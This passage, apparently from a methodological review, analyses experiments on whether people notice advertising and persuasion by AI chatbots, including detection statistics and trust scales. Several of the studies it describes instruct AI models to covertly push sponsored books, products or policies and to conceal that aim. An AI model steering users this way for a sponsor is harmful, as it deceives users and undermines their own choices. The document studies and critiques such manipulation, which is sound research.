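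The researchers hid the study's purpose by also asking about ordinary content, and asked directly about advertisements only at the end. Coders then used each participant's comments and answers to judge whether that person had recognized each advertisement. Recognition rose from about 47% with the original labels to 68% with the clearer ones.

This method avoids suggesting the answer to participants, but it relies on the coders' judgement. Two coders judging the same person agreed 79.2% of the time. For search advertisements, about three-quarters of the improvement came from cases that coders would otherwise have marked "unclear". Some of those people may have recognized the advertisements either way, but said so more plainly when the label was clearer.

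The FTC staff acknowledged that they had not tested how people interpreted content that wasn't advertising, so the study has no false-alarm rate. Some participants called any search result that promoted a company an "ad", whether or not the company had paid for it. Because each participant saw both kinds of label, general suspicion can't easily explain the whole improvement. Still, clearer labels may have made people more suspicious of everything else on the page, which the study couldn't detect.

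The eye tracking shows why noticing a label and recognizing an advertisement need separate tests. Eight people failed to recognize a Subaru advertisement with a clearer label, and seven of them apparently never looked at the label. But most of those who failed to recognize an advertisement on a *Chicago Tribune* page had looked at its "Paid Post" label. A larger label might have helped the people who missed the Subaru advertisement, while those who had looked at "Paid Post" needed different words.

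People also spent 21% less time looking at advertisements with clearer labels. Recognizing them as advertisements can't have caused this, because the drop became slightly larger when the staff controlled for recognition in the original analysis. The staff warned against measuring viewing time instead of testing whether people understand that something is an advertisement. However, *User Interaction with Digital Platforms*, a 2026 conference presentation by the FTC economists Lew and Raval, describes the drop as happening "once people knew they were ads".

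### Building a fair comparison

A control condition without promotion is useful only if it otherwise resembles the promotional one. If the promotional chatbot names eight brands and the control chatbot names none, people can score perfectly by reporting promotion whenever they remember a brand. The resulting d′ would measure how well they notice brand names. A better control chatbot would name about as many products but choose them on merit.

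Even with a good comparison, a low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean that people can't tell the difference. In the experiment with covertly manipulative shopping agents, 5 of the 38 people who used the plain manipulative agent mentioned ulterior motives or influence, compared with none of the 40 who used the neutral one. A false-alarm rate of zero makes z infinite, so researchers commonly add half to each count and one to each total. That gives rates of 14.1% (5.5 / 39) and 1.2% (0.5 / 41), and

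d′ = −1.08 − (−2.25) = 1.17

This is higher than in the invented example, where half the shoppers detected the promotion. The criterion is 1.66, so people were very reluctant to report influence, as expected with an open question. But the estimate is extremely uncertain, because the data don't rule out a true false-alarm rate of 9%, which would make d′ only about 0.2.

Larger samples give more precise estimates of d′. In the invented example, with 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. With 30 per group, roughly the size of Tang and colleagues' groups, it would run from about 0.3 to 1.7. Showing that a warning leaves sensitivity unchanged is even harder, because the difference in d′ between the warned and unwarned groups has a margin of error of about 0.54 even with all 400 shoppers.

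If each person makes several judgements, researchers can calculate d′ for individuals as well as for the whole sample. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did this with participants' judgements of whether their teammates were AI or human. Most chatbot experiments give each person only one conversation, so they can estimate d′ only for a group. The group's d′ tends to understate how well individuals can tell, because some people readily say a product is promoted and others hardly ever do. If everyone has a d′ of 1 and their thresholds vary with a standard deviation of 1, the group's d′ will be 1/√2, or about 0.71. But if each person has several conversations, the first question about promotion alerts them to it in all the later ones.

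Researchers can also show people two answers, one with promotion and one without, and ask which is promotional. Someone who suspects everything gains no advantage, because they still have to choose one. With a d′ of 0.99, people would choose correctly about 76% of the time.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave annotators pairs of answers with the same advertisement in different places, and asked them in which answer it was easier to notice. The researchers collected 18,576 judgements of this and five other qualities, based on 258 conversations. The more visible positions tended to be less popular overall. Comparing pairs is a good way to rank positions by visibility, but the annotators knew there was an advertisement, so their judgements can't be used to estimate how many unsuspecting users would notice it.

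### Memory without recognition

An advertisement can still influence people who fail every recognition test for it. Psychologists use the term "implicit memory" when an earlier experience affects what someone thinks or does, although they don't consciously remember it. For example, someone who doesn't remember a chatbot mentioning Nike might still think of Nike first when asked to name a shoe company.

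In two online experiments for *Monetizing the Conversation*, Zhuang, Chen and Wan (2026) compared text and image advertisements in AI chatbots, placed above or below the conversation, in a sidebar or within the chat itself. They found evidence that blended advertisements left implicit memories of the brand even though explicit recognition was low. Among text advertisements, those at the top were the most effective because they caught people's attention first. Image advertisements in the sidebar did little for brand recognition.

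Advertisements did not lower reported satisfaction or trust in these experiments. Steady trust is a sign of acceptance only if people noticed the advertisements, so recognition results help to interpret this finding.

Tests of implicit memory need a condition without advertising too, because many people would think of Nike anyway. Remembering a brand also doesn't mean buying it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Liao, Sun and Evans, 2026) measured intention to buy, which is closer to a purchase, in an experiment with 303 people on advertisements in and around AI-written search summaries. People were less likely to recognize advertisements inside the summaries, even with a disclosure, and those who didn't recognize them reported a stronger intention to buy.

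The experiment by Liao and colleagues doesn't establish that failing to notice an advertisement makes it more persuasive. They randomized the position of the advertisement and the disclosure, but they couldn't randomize who recognized the advertisement. People who read carelessly may both miss advertisements and give generous ratings. Someone who already likes a product may also be less inclined to see a recommendation for it as advertising. In addition, participants reported only what they intended to buy.

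## Comparing what people say with what they choose

Salvi and colleagues recorded which book each e-book reader chose, then asked the same readers how they felt about the service and whether they had noticed any bias. The chatbot's sales pitch strongly affected which books they chose but barely changed their ratings.

### Five ways to promote a book

The research consisted of two preregistered experiments, which means that the researchers recorded their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data. The 2,012 participants read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each looked for a book to receive after the study, using one of five versions of the shop:

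- Search: readers used an ordinary search box. Each page showed ten books, with two sponsored ones at the top.
- Neutral chat: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and catalogue descriptions for all.
- Persuasion: the screen was the same, but the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but readers got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label.
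- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book without raising suspicion.

About 400 people used each version. Those in the chat versions each talked to one of five AI models, assigned at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

The instructions for ordinary persuasion already prohibited the chatbot from revealing that it was promoting anything. The concealed version also required it to be subtle and to describe all five books at similar length.

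| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Overall experience (1–5) | Confidence in the choice (1–5) | Kept the book over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 3.85 | 3.85 | 33.1% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 4.16 | 3.84 | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 4.16 | 3.79 | 37.6% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 4.03 | 3.78 | 38.7% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 4.08 | 3.76 | 38.2% |

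### What the choices show

Because a random fifth of the displayed books are sponsored, the baseline is 20% even if readers don't choose at random. Suppose every reader who asks for a war novel wants the same bestseller. The software will have sponsored that bestseller for about one in five of them, so about 20% will take a sponsored book without being influenced. The baseline is still 20% if someone searches three times and sees 15 books, because three of the 15 will be sponsored.

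With search, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, which could easily differ from 20% by chance. The rate with neutral chat was clearly above 20%, but not clearly above the rate with search. So without a sales pitch, neither a conversation nor first place in a row of books had much effect.

Comparing persuasion with neutral chat gives the fairest estimate of the pitch's effect, because both used the same screen and order of books. The difference is 34.4 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues emphasize that persuasion nearly tripled the search rate, but those two conditions differ in interface as well as pitch.

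These figures also show roughly how many people changed their choice because of the pitch. Assuming it drove nobody away from a sponsored book, it changed the choice of about 47% of those who would otherwise have taken an unsponsored one (34.4 / 73.2), and about 44% of those who took a sponsored book after the pitch would have done so in neutral chat anyway (26.8 / 61.2).

Concealed persuasion had a weaker effect, but it still raised sponsored choices by 13.8 points compared with neutral chat. Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the label and warning than with ordinary persuasion, but this difference could be due to chance. The concealed and labelled versions ran in February and the other three in January, so comparisons between the two sets are less reliable.

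All five AI models pushed people towards sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models and concluded that current leading models in general have this persuasive ability. But the rates under ordinary persuasion ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and with only about 80 people per model in each version, the experiment could have missed sizeable differences.

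The chatbots seem to have persuaded readers largely by making the unsponsored books look worse. Readers chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot attached more caveats to the unsponsored books or described them with less enthusiasm. They also did so more often when it tailored its pitch to their tastes, but this correlation was weaker. Because the models chose their own tactics, these correlations may not be causal. For example, a chatbot may have found more to criticize in the other books when the sponsored one suited the reader's request unusually well.

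### What the ratings missed

Readers rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5 whether the chatbot was neutral or persuasive. The difference was 0.004 points, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a difference larger than about 0.13 in either direction. A company that monitored only this rating would have seen no change when its chatbot started pushing paid products, even though more than twice as many customers chose them.

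All four chat versions scored higher than search for overall experience. Salvi and colleagues write that the same was true of satisfaction, a score that combines statements about things such as ease of use, relevance and feeling in control. But in their detailed results, only neutral chat (4.19) and ordinary persuasion (4.16) scored significantly higher than search (4.00) on satisfaction. The labelled and concealed versions both scored 4.11.

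Chat users enjoyed the process more, but they were not significantly more confident that they had found the right book or more likely to say they would read it within a month. Confidence was between 3.76 and 3.85 in all five groups. An "experience" question may therefore mostly measure how pleasant the shopping was.

Answers to the question about bias only weakly reflected the chatbot's persuasion. Persuasion raised reports of bias by 11.7 points compared with neutral chat, about a third of its effect on choices. Concealed persuasion raised them by only 4.0 points, which could be due to chance.

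Salvi and colleagues describe concealment as making the chatbot's influence nearly invisible, but it also made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with ordinary persuasion, concealment reduced the extra sponsored choices by about 60% (from 34.4 points to 13.8) and the extra reports of bias by about 66% (from 11.7 points to 4.0). People may have noticed less bias mainly because the chatbot steered them less. The data are too noisy to show whether concealment also made a given amount of steering harder to detect.

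Ordinary persuasion moved at least 34.4% of the group, but only 22.3% reported bias. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows that the pitch moved at least about 12% of the group without their reporting bias, even if it also moved everyone who did report it. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the people who reported bias must have resisted the pitch. For the concealed version, the same subtraction gives a negative number (13.8 − 14.6), so it sets no minimum.

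### Rebuilding the detection score

To measure detection, the researchers asked, "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" People who said yes then saw a list of all the books the chatbot had recommended to them and marked the ones it seemed to favour. Their score was the share of marked books that were sponsored. Anyone who said no scored zero.

The group's average score is therefore the share who reported bias multiplied by the average accuracy of those who did. For ordinary persuasion,

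0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or 17.9%

The same calculation gives about 35% for labelled persuasion and 10% for concealed persuasion, close to the published 35.1% and 9.5%. The small differences arise because the researchers weighted the five AI models equally when averaging each figure.

The score is based on the share of the books a participant marked that were sponsored, but it is easy to misread as a number of people. Salvi and colleagues write that fewer than one in five participants identified the promoted products, yet a participant who marked two books, one of them sponsored, added half a point to the total. Omissions aren't penalized, so someone who saw three sponsored books and marked only one got full marks.

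The word "bias" is also ambiguous. In the labelled version, everyone received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, yet about 60% said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some may instead have thought that openly declared promotion isn't bias, in which case their answer was reasonable but was scored as a failure. Asking whether the chatbot had promoted any books would have avoided this ambiguity.

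### A rough estimate of sensitivity

Every version of the shop promoted sponsored books in some way, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Neutral chat is the closest substitute for a promotion-free chatbot. If its 10.7% serves as the false-alarm rate, then sensitivity (d′), the measure of how well people tell promotion from its absence, is

d′ = z(0.223) − z(0.107) = −0.76 − (−1.24) = 0.48

That is about half the 0.99 in the invented phone example. Counting only sampling error, the range is about 0.27 to 0.69. For concealed persuasion, d′ is about 0.19, and its range includes zero.

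Neutral chat is an imperfect stand-in because it put the sponsored book first, and some readers may have noticed. The 43 people who reported bias there marked books correctly 37.6% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If about a fifth of them had spotted the placement and the rest were guessing, the false-alarm rate would be closer to 8%, and d′ for ordinary persuasion would rise to about 0.6.

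The stand-in works worst for labelled persuasion. It gives a d′ of about 1 there, but only those readers had received a warning, and a warning can also raise false alarms.

### Keep the book or take a dollar

Choosing a book cost the readers nothing, so Salvi and colleagues tested how much they wanted it by letting each reader keep the book or give it up for a $1 bonus. In a pilot study with a $2 bonus, almost everyone took the money, so too few kept the book to show any differences. At $1, about 35% kept the book.

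Most people preferred a dollar to an e-book, even though the books cost $7.40 on average. A book's price is a poor guide to what it is worth to someone who wasn't planning to buy it. The researchers learned only after collecting the data that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so this can't have affected anyone's decision. They paid people the retail price instead.

The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot produced "genuine conviction". They argue that people who had been pressured into taking books they didn't want would have given them up for cash.

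The data count against widespread regret and, if anything, suggest that persuasion made people keener on their books. Readers kept their books 7.4 percentage points more often after persuasion than after neutral chat, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points less often to 16.5 points more often. All three persuasion groups kept their books at higher rates than either of the other two groups. The combined rates were 38.2% for the persuasion groups and 31.7% for the others, a larger gap than chance would usually produce, although this comparison was not planned.

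However, a single offer of $1 is a coarse measure. A reader who would value their own favourite at $4 but values the sponsored book at $2 would keep either book, so the test misses the loss. A reader who values the two books at 80 cents and 20 cents would take the dollar either way. The test detects a loss only when the favourite is worth more than $1 to the reader and the sponsored book is worth less. Offering a series of amounts, such as from 25 cents to $5, would reveal losses that the single offer misses.

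The group average could also hide losses for some people. An enthusiastic description may have made the book more valuable to people who would have taken it anyway, offsetting any disappointment among those who would have preferred another.

Readers who were convinced they wanted the book may still have been manipulated. They decided whether to keep it within minutes of the pitch and before reading it, so all they knew about it came from the shop, including the chatbot's praise. A good sales pitch makes people want the product, so their willingness to keep the book shows that the pitch was still working, but not whether the praise was deserved.

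### How people reacted to the truth

The researchers then told everyone about the promotion, identified the sponsored books, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 5.2 points after either ordinary or concealed persuasion, 5.0 after labelled persuasion, 3.2 after neutral chat and 1.2 after search.

In the ordinary persuasion group, 26 people switched from the book to the money, about a sixth of those who had first kept their book, and five switched the other way. Salvi and colleagues take the others' decision to keep their book as further evidence of conviction. But some of them had just learned that their book was not sponsored, so they had no reason to change their minds. The reaction of people who had taken a sponsored book would be more informative than the group's average.

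Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop to resentment at being manipulated, and suggest that trust built through conversation may be especially fragile. The comparison with neutral chat makes this less certain. The neutral chatbot made no sales pitch, yet its users also gave up books after learning about the study. The drop was 2.0 points larger after persuasion than after neutral chat, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. Neutral chat and search differed by 2.0 points too, again within the margin of error. The 4-point gap between persuasion and search is harder to attribute to chance, but those two versions differ in more than whether users had a conversation.

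Some people may have changed their minds because they were asked twice, as the switches from money to book suggest. Others may have thought the researchers expected them to object. A comparison group that received the offer twice without learning anything in between would show how much of the drop was unrelated to the revelation.

### When a sponsored choice is a bad choice

The choice data show that the chatbot steered people toward the sponsored book, but not that this left them worse off. Whether it did depends on how well that book suited them compared with the one they would otherwise have chosen.

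Suppose a reader would rate the five books on the screen 9, 7, 7, 6 and 6 out of 10 after reading them. A sponsored book picked at random would get 7 on average. If the reader can recognize the best book from its description, steering them to the sponsored one lowers their rating by two points on average. If the descriptions are so uninformative that the reader can only choose at random, steering makes no difference on average, because their own choice would also get 7. Both cases count equally towards the 61.2%.

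The design probably kept any losses small. The software picked the five books that best matched the reader's request, so the sponsored one was usually a reasonable suggestion. Someone looking for a laptop or a loan could lose much more. But real advertisers try to reach people who are likely to want their products, so the sponsored option could be a better fit than a random one.

The closest measure of fit in the experiment is readers' confidence in their choice, but they reported it before reading the book. Researchers could ask a month later whether people had finished the book and what they thought of it. They could also design the options so that one is clearly best, as in the experiment where manipulative agents steered people towards products that looked like scams.

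A reader may enjoy a book that suits them perfectly and still resent the hidden influence. If a chatbot invents reasons not to read the other four books, their writers also lose out, and no survey of readers would detect that.

### Trust ratings and following advice

Research on AI advice outside shopping also finds that people's ratings are a weak guide to their behaviour. This matters for commercial chatbots because trust is often measured in place of reliance, which is harder to observe.

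The clearest comparison comes from *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, July 2026). In this study, 385 people in the UK read a description of someone's symptoms and decided whether that person needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or no care. They then read AI-written advice, decided again and rated their trust. The researchers looked only at the 146 people whose first answer differed from the advice, because people who already agreed with the AI couldn't show reliance by agreeing again.

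| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching to the AI's answer | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in this piece of advice (new scale) | 0.35 | 12% |
| Trust in automation (the 12-item scale) | 0.24 | 6% |
| General tendency to trust technology | 0.07 | 0.5% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. More specific questionnaires predicted behaviour better, although with 146 people the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 could be due to chance. Even 0.35 may overstate how well the new scale predicts behaviour, because people rated their trust after deciding, and those who had just followed the advice had a reason to call it trustworthy.

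The correlations are weak partly because a single decision is a noisy measure of how much someone tends to rely on AI, just as a single question is a noisy measure of an attitude. If only 30% of the variation in such decisions reflected a stable tendency, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.24 (0.44 × √0.3). Recording several decisions per person would test trust scales more fairly.

Other studies report similar or weaker links. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web-based experiment with dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's advice, equivalent to a correlation of 0.24. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found no correlation between a ten-item trust score and how much people's accuracy improved with an AI's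 help. The score had an alpha of 0.84, so unreliable ratings probably don't explain the result. But improvement measures reliance only indirectly, because people can follow bad advice without becoming more accurate.

The kind of trust may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI and found that only trust in its competence significantly predicted reliance, and only weakly. If this holds for shopping, people might distrust a chatbot's motives and still buy what it recommends, as long as they think it knows the products. The study didn't test this, though, and trust in motives might matter more when people know the chatbot has a sponsor.

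Pooling data from different systems or conditions can make trust look like a better predictor of people's choices than it is. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust correlated with agreement with the AI at 0.425 across all participants, but the correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions. This can happen when the conditions that produce more trust also produce more agreement, even though the more trusting people within each condition agree less.

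People sometimes follow advice from a system they rate poorly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. In one condition, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer every time. It still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. They later rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7.

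This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the students had very little confidence in their own answer to the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test with answers that people had got right and felt sure of, the unhelpful adviser changed only 21% of them, and a helpful one changed 67%.

In the same research, average ratings tracked reliance reasonably well when people got feedback. The consistently helpful adviser in the first experiment was rated 4.1 and persuaded 95% of students, while one that was right half the time was rated 3.9 and persuaded 80%. So ratings can rank advisers correctly even if they predict little about what a particular person will do.

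Without feedback, reliance no longer depended on the adviser's record. The unhelpful adviser persuaded 48% of people and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Shoppers usually lack this feedback, because they rarely find out whether the phone they didn't buy would have suited them better.

With feedback, the students could tell that the unhelpful adviser was often wrong, but not why. They thought the adviser was about as likely to have made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). A shopper who receives bad recommendations may likewise think the chatbot is incompetent and never suspect a sponsor's influence.

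Ratings can also exaggerate changes in behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of research on automation, found that making a system more reliable raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised people's use of the system. In the e-book experiment, by contrast, choices changed a lot while ratings barely changed. Changes in ratings don't convert to changes in behaviour at a fixed rate, so a company can't use a steady trust score to estimate how much its chatbot is influencing sales.

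Measuring reliance alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't show whether people were right to follow the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. Both measures matter, because in the dermatology experiment the doctors who trusted the AI more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at sticking to their own correct judgement when the AI was wrong. An equivalent test for a commercial chatbot would record how often shoppers choose the sponsored product when it suits them best, and how often they turn it down when it doesn't.

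## How labels, question order and debriefing change the answers

If researchers tell participants that a study is about hidden advertising, people will look for ads in the chatbot's answers, which few ordinary users do. Inventing another purpose deceives participants about something they would probably want to know.

Tang and colleagues deceived participants with a cover story about the chatbot's personality. They explained afterwards that they had not wanted people to look for advertisements, or to see the chatbot as an adversary because of an existing dislike of advertising. But a cover story protects only the answers given before the questionnaire mentions advertising.

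### One survey in two orders

In an invented example, 400 people use a chatbot, and half of them get a version with hidden advertisements. Everyone rates their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7 and answers the question "Was the chatbot advertising to you?" A random half of each group gets the trust question first.

| Average trust | Trust question first | Advertising question first |
|---|---|---|
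| Chatbot with hidden advertisements | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Chatbot without advertisements | 5.2 | 4.7 |

The advertising chatbot comes out slightly ahead on trust when the trust question is asked first, and behind when the advertising question is asked first. Both results are valid, but they measure trust under different conditions. The left column measures trust among people thinking about whatever they happened to notice, which is close to ordinary use. The right column measures trust among people who have just considered whether the chatbot was selling them something.

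The chatbot without advertisements also loses half a point when the advertising question comes first, and that drop can't be a reaction to advertisements. The advertising chatbot loses 1.1 points, so about 0.6 points of its drop are specific to it, presumably because people thought back and recognized advertising. A researcher who used only the advertising-first order would still get a fair comparison between the chatbots (a difference of 0.4), but would be wrong to report 4.3 as everyday users' level of trust.

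Question order can also affect answers to the advertising question. Someone who has just given a chatbot 6 out of 7 for trust may be reluctant to then accuse it of advertising. Asking about trust first therefore keeps the advertising question from influencing the trust score, but it may lower the detection rate.

Researchers could also ask everyone about trust twice, before and after the advertising question. Comparing each person's two answers reduces noise. But people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or guess the purpose of the study from the repetition. An influential 2021 article by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed these worries. However, a later paper on *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

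### When participants turned against the advertisements

Tang and colleagues asked about trust first. Six open questions followed the ratings, the fifth about products and brands and the sixth about "sponsored" buttons. On the next page, which announced questions about chatbots and advertising, participants rated whether the chatbot had been advertising and whether it had tried to manipulate them. According to Tang and colleagues, this is when participants mostly began to see the advertisements negatively.

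One explanation is that the questions made people realize what had happened to them, and some did write that they felt tricked. But the same page asked everyone for the "benefits or drawbacks" of advertising through chatbots, which can prompt criticism whether or not the person has experienced it.

The control groups, whose chatbot had no instructions to advertise, help separate these explanations. About 58% of the 57 people in these groups responded negatively, compared with 71% of the 119 people in the advertising groups, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10). Most of the negativity therefore didn't depend on having seen the advertisements. The 26 people who named manipulation as a drawback also came from all the groups, so their comments are better evidence of what people think of chatbot advertising than of how this chatbot treated them.

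A cleaner test would have shown a random half of the participants the advertising page before they gave their ratings. If the page had lowered ratings more in the advertising groups than in the control groups, the extra drop would have been a reaction to the chatbot.

### One persuasive chatbot, three levels of disclosure

Researchers can also vary what people know before they talk to the chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) did this with 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for policies rather than products. They collected the data in late July 2026, the week before the EU's AI Act began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI.

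Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale and then exchanged messages with a chatbot, supposedly on behalf of a campaign for that policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. Participants had to complete two rounds and could continue for up to six. They then rated the policy again and answered questions about the conversation.

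The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and its server had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen. A control group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card with an "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner during it. For the remaining participants, the card also warned, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the policy, quoted the chatbot's instructions and explained that the chatbot had to keep its goal secret.

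| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label plus intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Felt deceived (1–7) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The manipulation figures are estimates for someone who started with a neutral view of the policy. The AI label had no detectable effect on persuasion or perceived manipulation. Also disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions cut persuasion roughly in half and raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 points compared with the label alone. It also made people feel less warmly towards the chatbot and more willing to penalize the campaign, but not significantly angrier.

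Since nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, some of the 12.6-point shift might have come from thinking about the policy for longer. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups.

The AI label probably failed because, even without it, 98% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI. Most shoppers do learn something new from a "Sponsored" label, so this result is weak evidence about advertising labels. Salvi and colleagues' experiment, in which labelling had a weak effect on book choices, is more relevant.

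### Testing for the absence of an effect

An ordinary significance test can't show that a label has no effect. It assumes there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A small or noisy study will usually fail to contradict it, even if the label matters a great deal.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about, and then test whether they can rule out anything that large in either direction. For persuasion, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 3.7 points. After adjusting for initial attitudes, they estimated that the AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The distances from the two limits, in standard errors, are

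(0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 = 3.06

(3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 = 2.96

Both exceed 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the data rule out a reduction or an increase of 3.7 points or more. The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer, since it runs from −1.97 to 2.08 and so lies inside the limits. With 30 people per group, as in the Michigan experiment, the same estimate would have had an interval from about −8 to 8. The result would still have been "not significant", but it would not have ruled out the possibility that the label removed more than half of the chatbot's influence.

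The conclusion depends on the limits. The 3.7-point limit is 29% of the 12.6-point shift, so a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence would have counted as equivalent to no label. The data rule out a reduction of more than about a sixth, which is stronger evidence than the test required. For perceived manipulation, the limits were 0.4 points in either direction, and the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.22.

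A company that reports that advertising has had "no impact" on trust, as OpenAI has done, could use the same method. It would need to say in advance how large a drop in trust it considers important, and then publish the interval.

### Remembering a label that was never there

At the end of the survey, 97.8% of the AI-label group said they remembered the label, as did 29.5% of the control group, who had not seen one. The control participants may have assumed there was a label because they had talked to an AI, or the question may have suggested it.

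People could still tell the difference very well. Treating these figures as hits and false alarms gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.55. When a label is harder to see, though, false memories can make up much of the result. In the Michigan experiment, 51.7% of the people who had a "Sponsored" label said they had noticed it. If 29.5% of people who missed it claimed to have seen it anyway, the share who really noticed would be only about 31%:

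(0.517 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) = 0.31

That correction is probably too harsh, because people had good reason to assume that an AI chatbot carried an AI label but less reason to imagine a sponsorship label. Only 1.4% of the AI-label group falsely remembered a more surprising disclosure, a statement of the chatbot's intent. The false-memory rate depends on how plausible the label is, so researchers have to measure it for the label they are testing by asking people who didn't see that label.

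### Understanding the chatbot or repeating the card?

The rise in perceived manipulation after the fuller disclosure has two possible explanations. The disclosure may have helped people recognize the chatbot's one-sided evidence as an attempt to steer them. Or they may have learned from the card that the chatbot had a hidden goal, and repeated this when asked whether it had tried to manipulate them. Since the card was accurate, both would produce the same score.

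Some of the evidence favours understanding. People who knew the chatbot's intent were about twice as likely to write phrases such as "I disagree" during the chat, before they had seen any questions about manipulation, so the information evidently affected how they took part in the conversation. They also didn't simply copy the card into their answers. Their average of 3.2 is below the midpoint of 4, which means they still leaned towards disagreeing that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them. Apparently many people don't regard a disclosed attempt to change their mind as manipulation.

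Other evidence is also consistent with participants repeating what the card told them. Persuasion knowledge rose the most, by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for perceived manipulation. One of the persuasion knowledge items was about whether the chatbot was trying to influence participants' opinions, and the card had just told them that it was. Another was about whether they could tell which strategies the chatbot was using, and the card had listed facts, data and expert opinions. Participants could have answered both correctly without reading the chat.

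A warning can make people argue with whatever a chatbot says next, however fair it is, so even disagreement during the chat doesn't prove that they recognized its attempt to manipulate them. Simple warnings about biased shopping software also made people more likely to accuse unbiased software of bias.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by attaching the same card to a chatbot that gives balanced information. Suppose people rate that chatbot 2.0 for manipulation without the card. If the card raises the rating to 2.6, the same increase as for the persuasive chatbot, people are mostly repeating what they read. If the rating stays near 2.0, they are checking the card against the conversation. A rating in between would show how much they are doing of each.

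Another useful condition would pair a persuasive chatbot with a card that falsely says it has instructions to be impartial. If perceived manipulation were then lower than without a card, the false information would have changed the score. Researchers could also show the accurate card after the chat but before the questions. People could not then use the card to argue with the chatbot, but they could still reinterpret what they remembered.

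The first two of these tests would require lying to some participants, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's cards were truthful. Their design can't isolate which part of the fuller card mattered, because the goal, the method and the instruction to conceal it always appeared together.

More elaborate warnings raise the same question. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For some, the interface named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and explained the hidden incentives. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal, and they rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical.

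In interviews about an early version of this interface, one person said the tags clarified a feeling that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", which suggests the tags helped that person understand the manipulation. But the experiment can't show whether people would have judged an honest chatbot just as harshly if the interface had flagged its replies by mistake, because every participant talked to a manipulative one.

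### Answers meant to please the researcher

Repeating a disclosure is closely related to a demand effect, a change in answers caused by participants guessing what the study is about or what is expected of them. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne argued that people in experiments try to be "good subjects" by working out the hypothesis from the recruitment message, the materials and the researcher's behaviour, and then helping to confirm it. Someone who talks to a pushy chatbot and is then asked about manipulation may well guess which answer would support the hypothesis.

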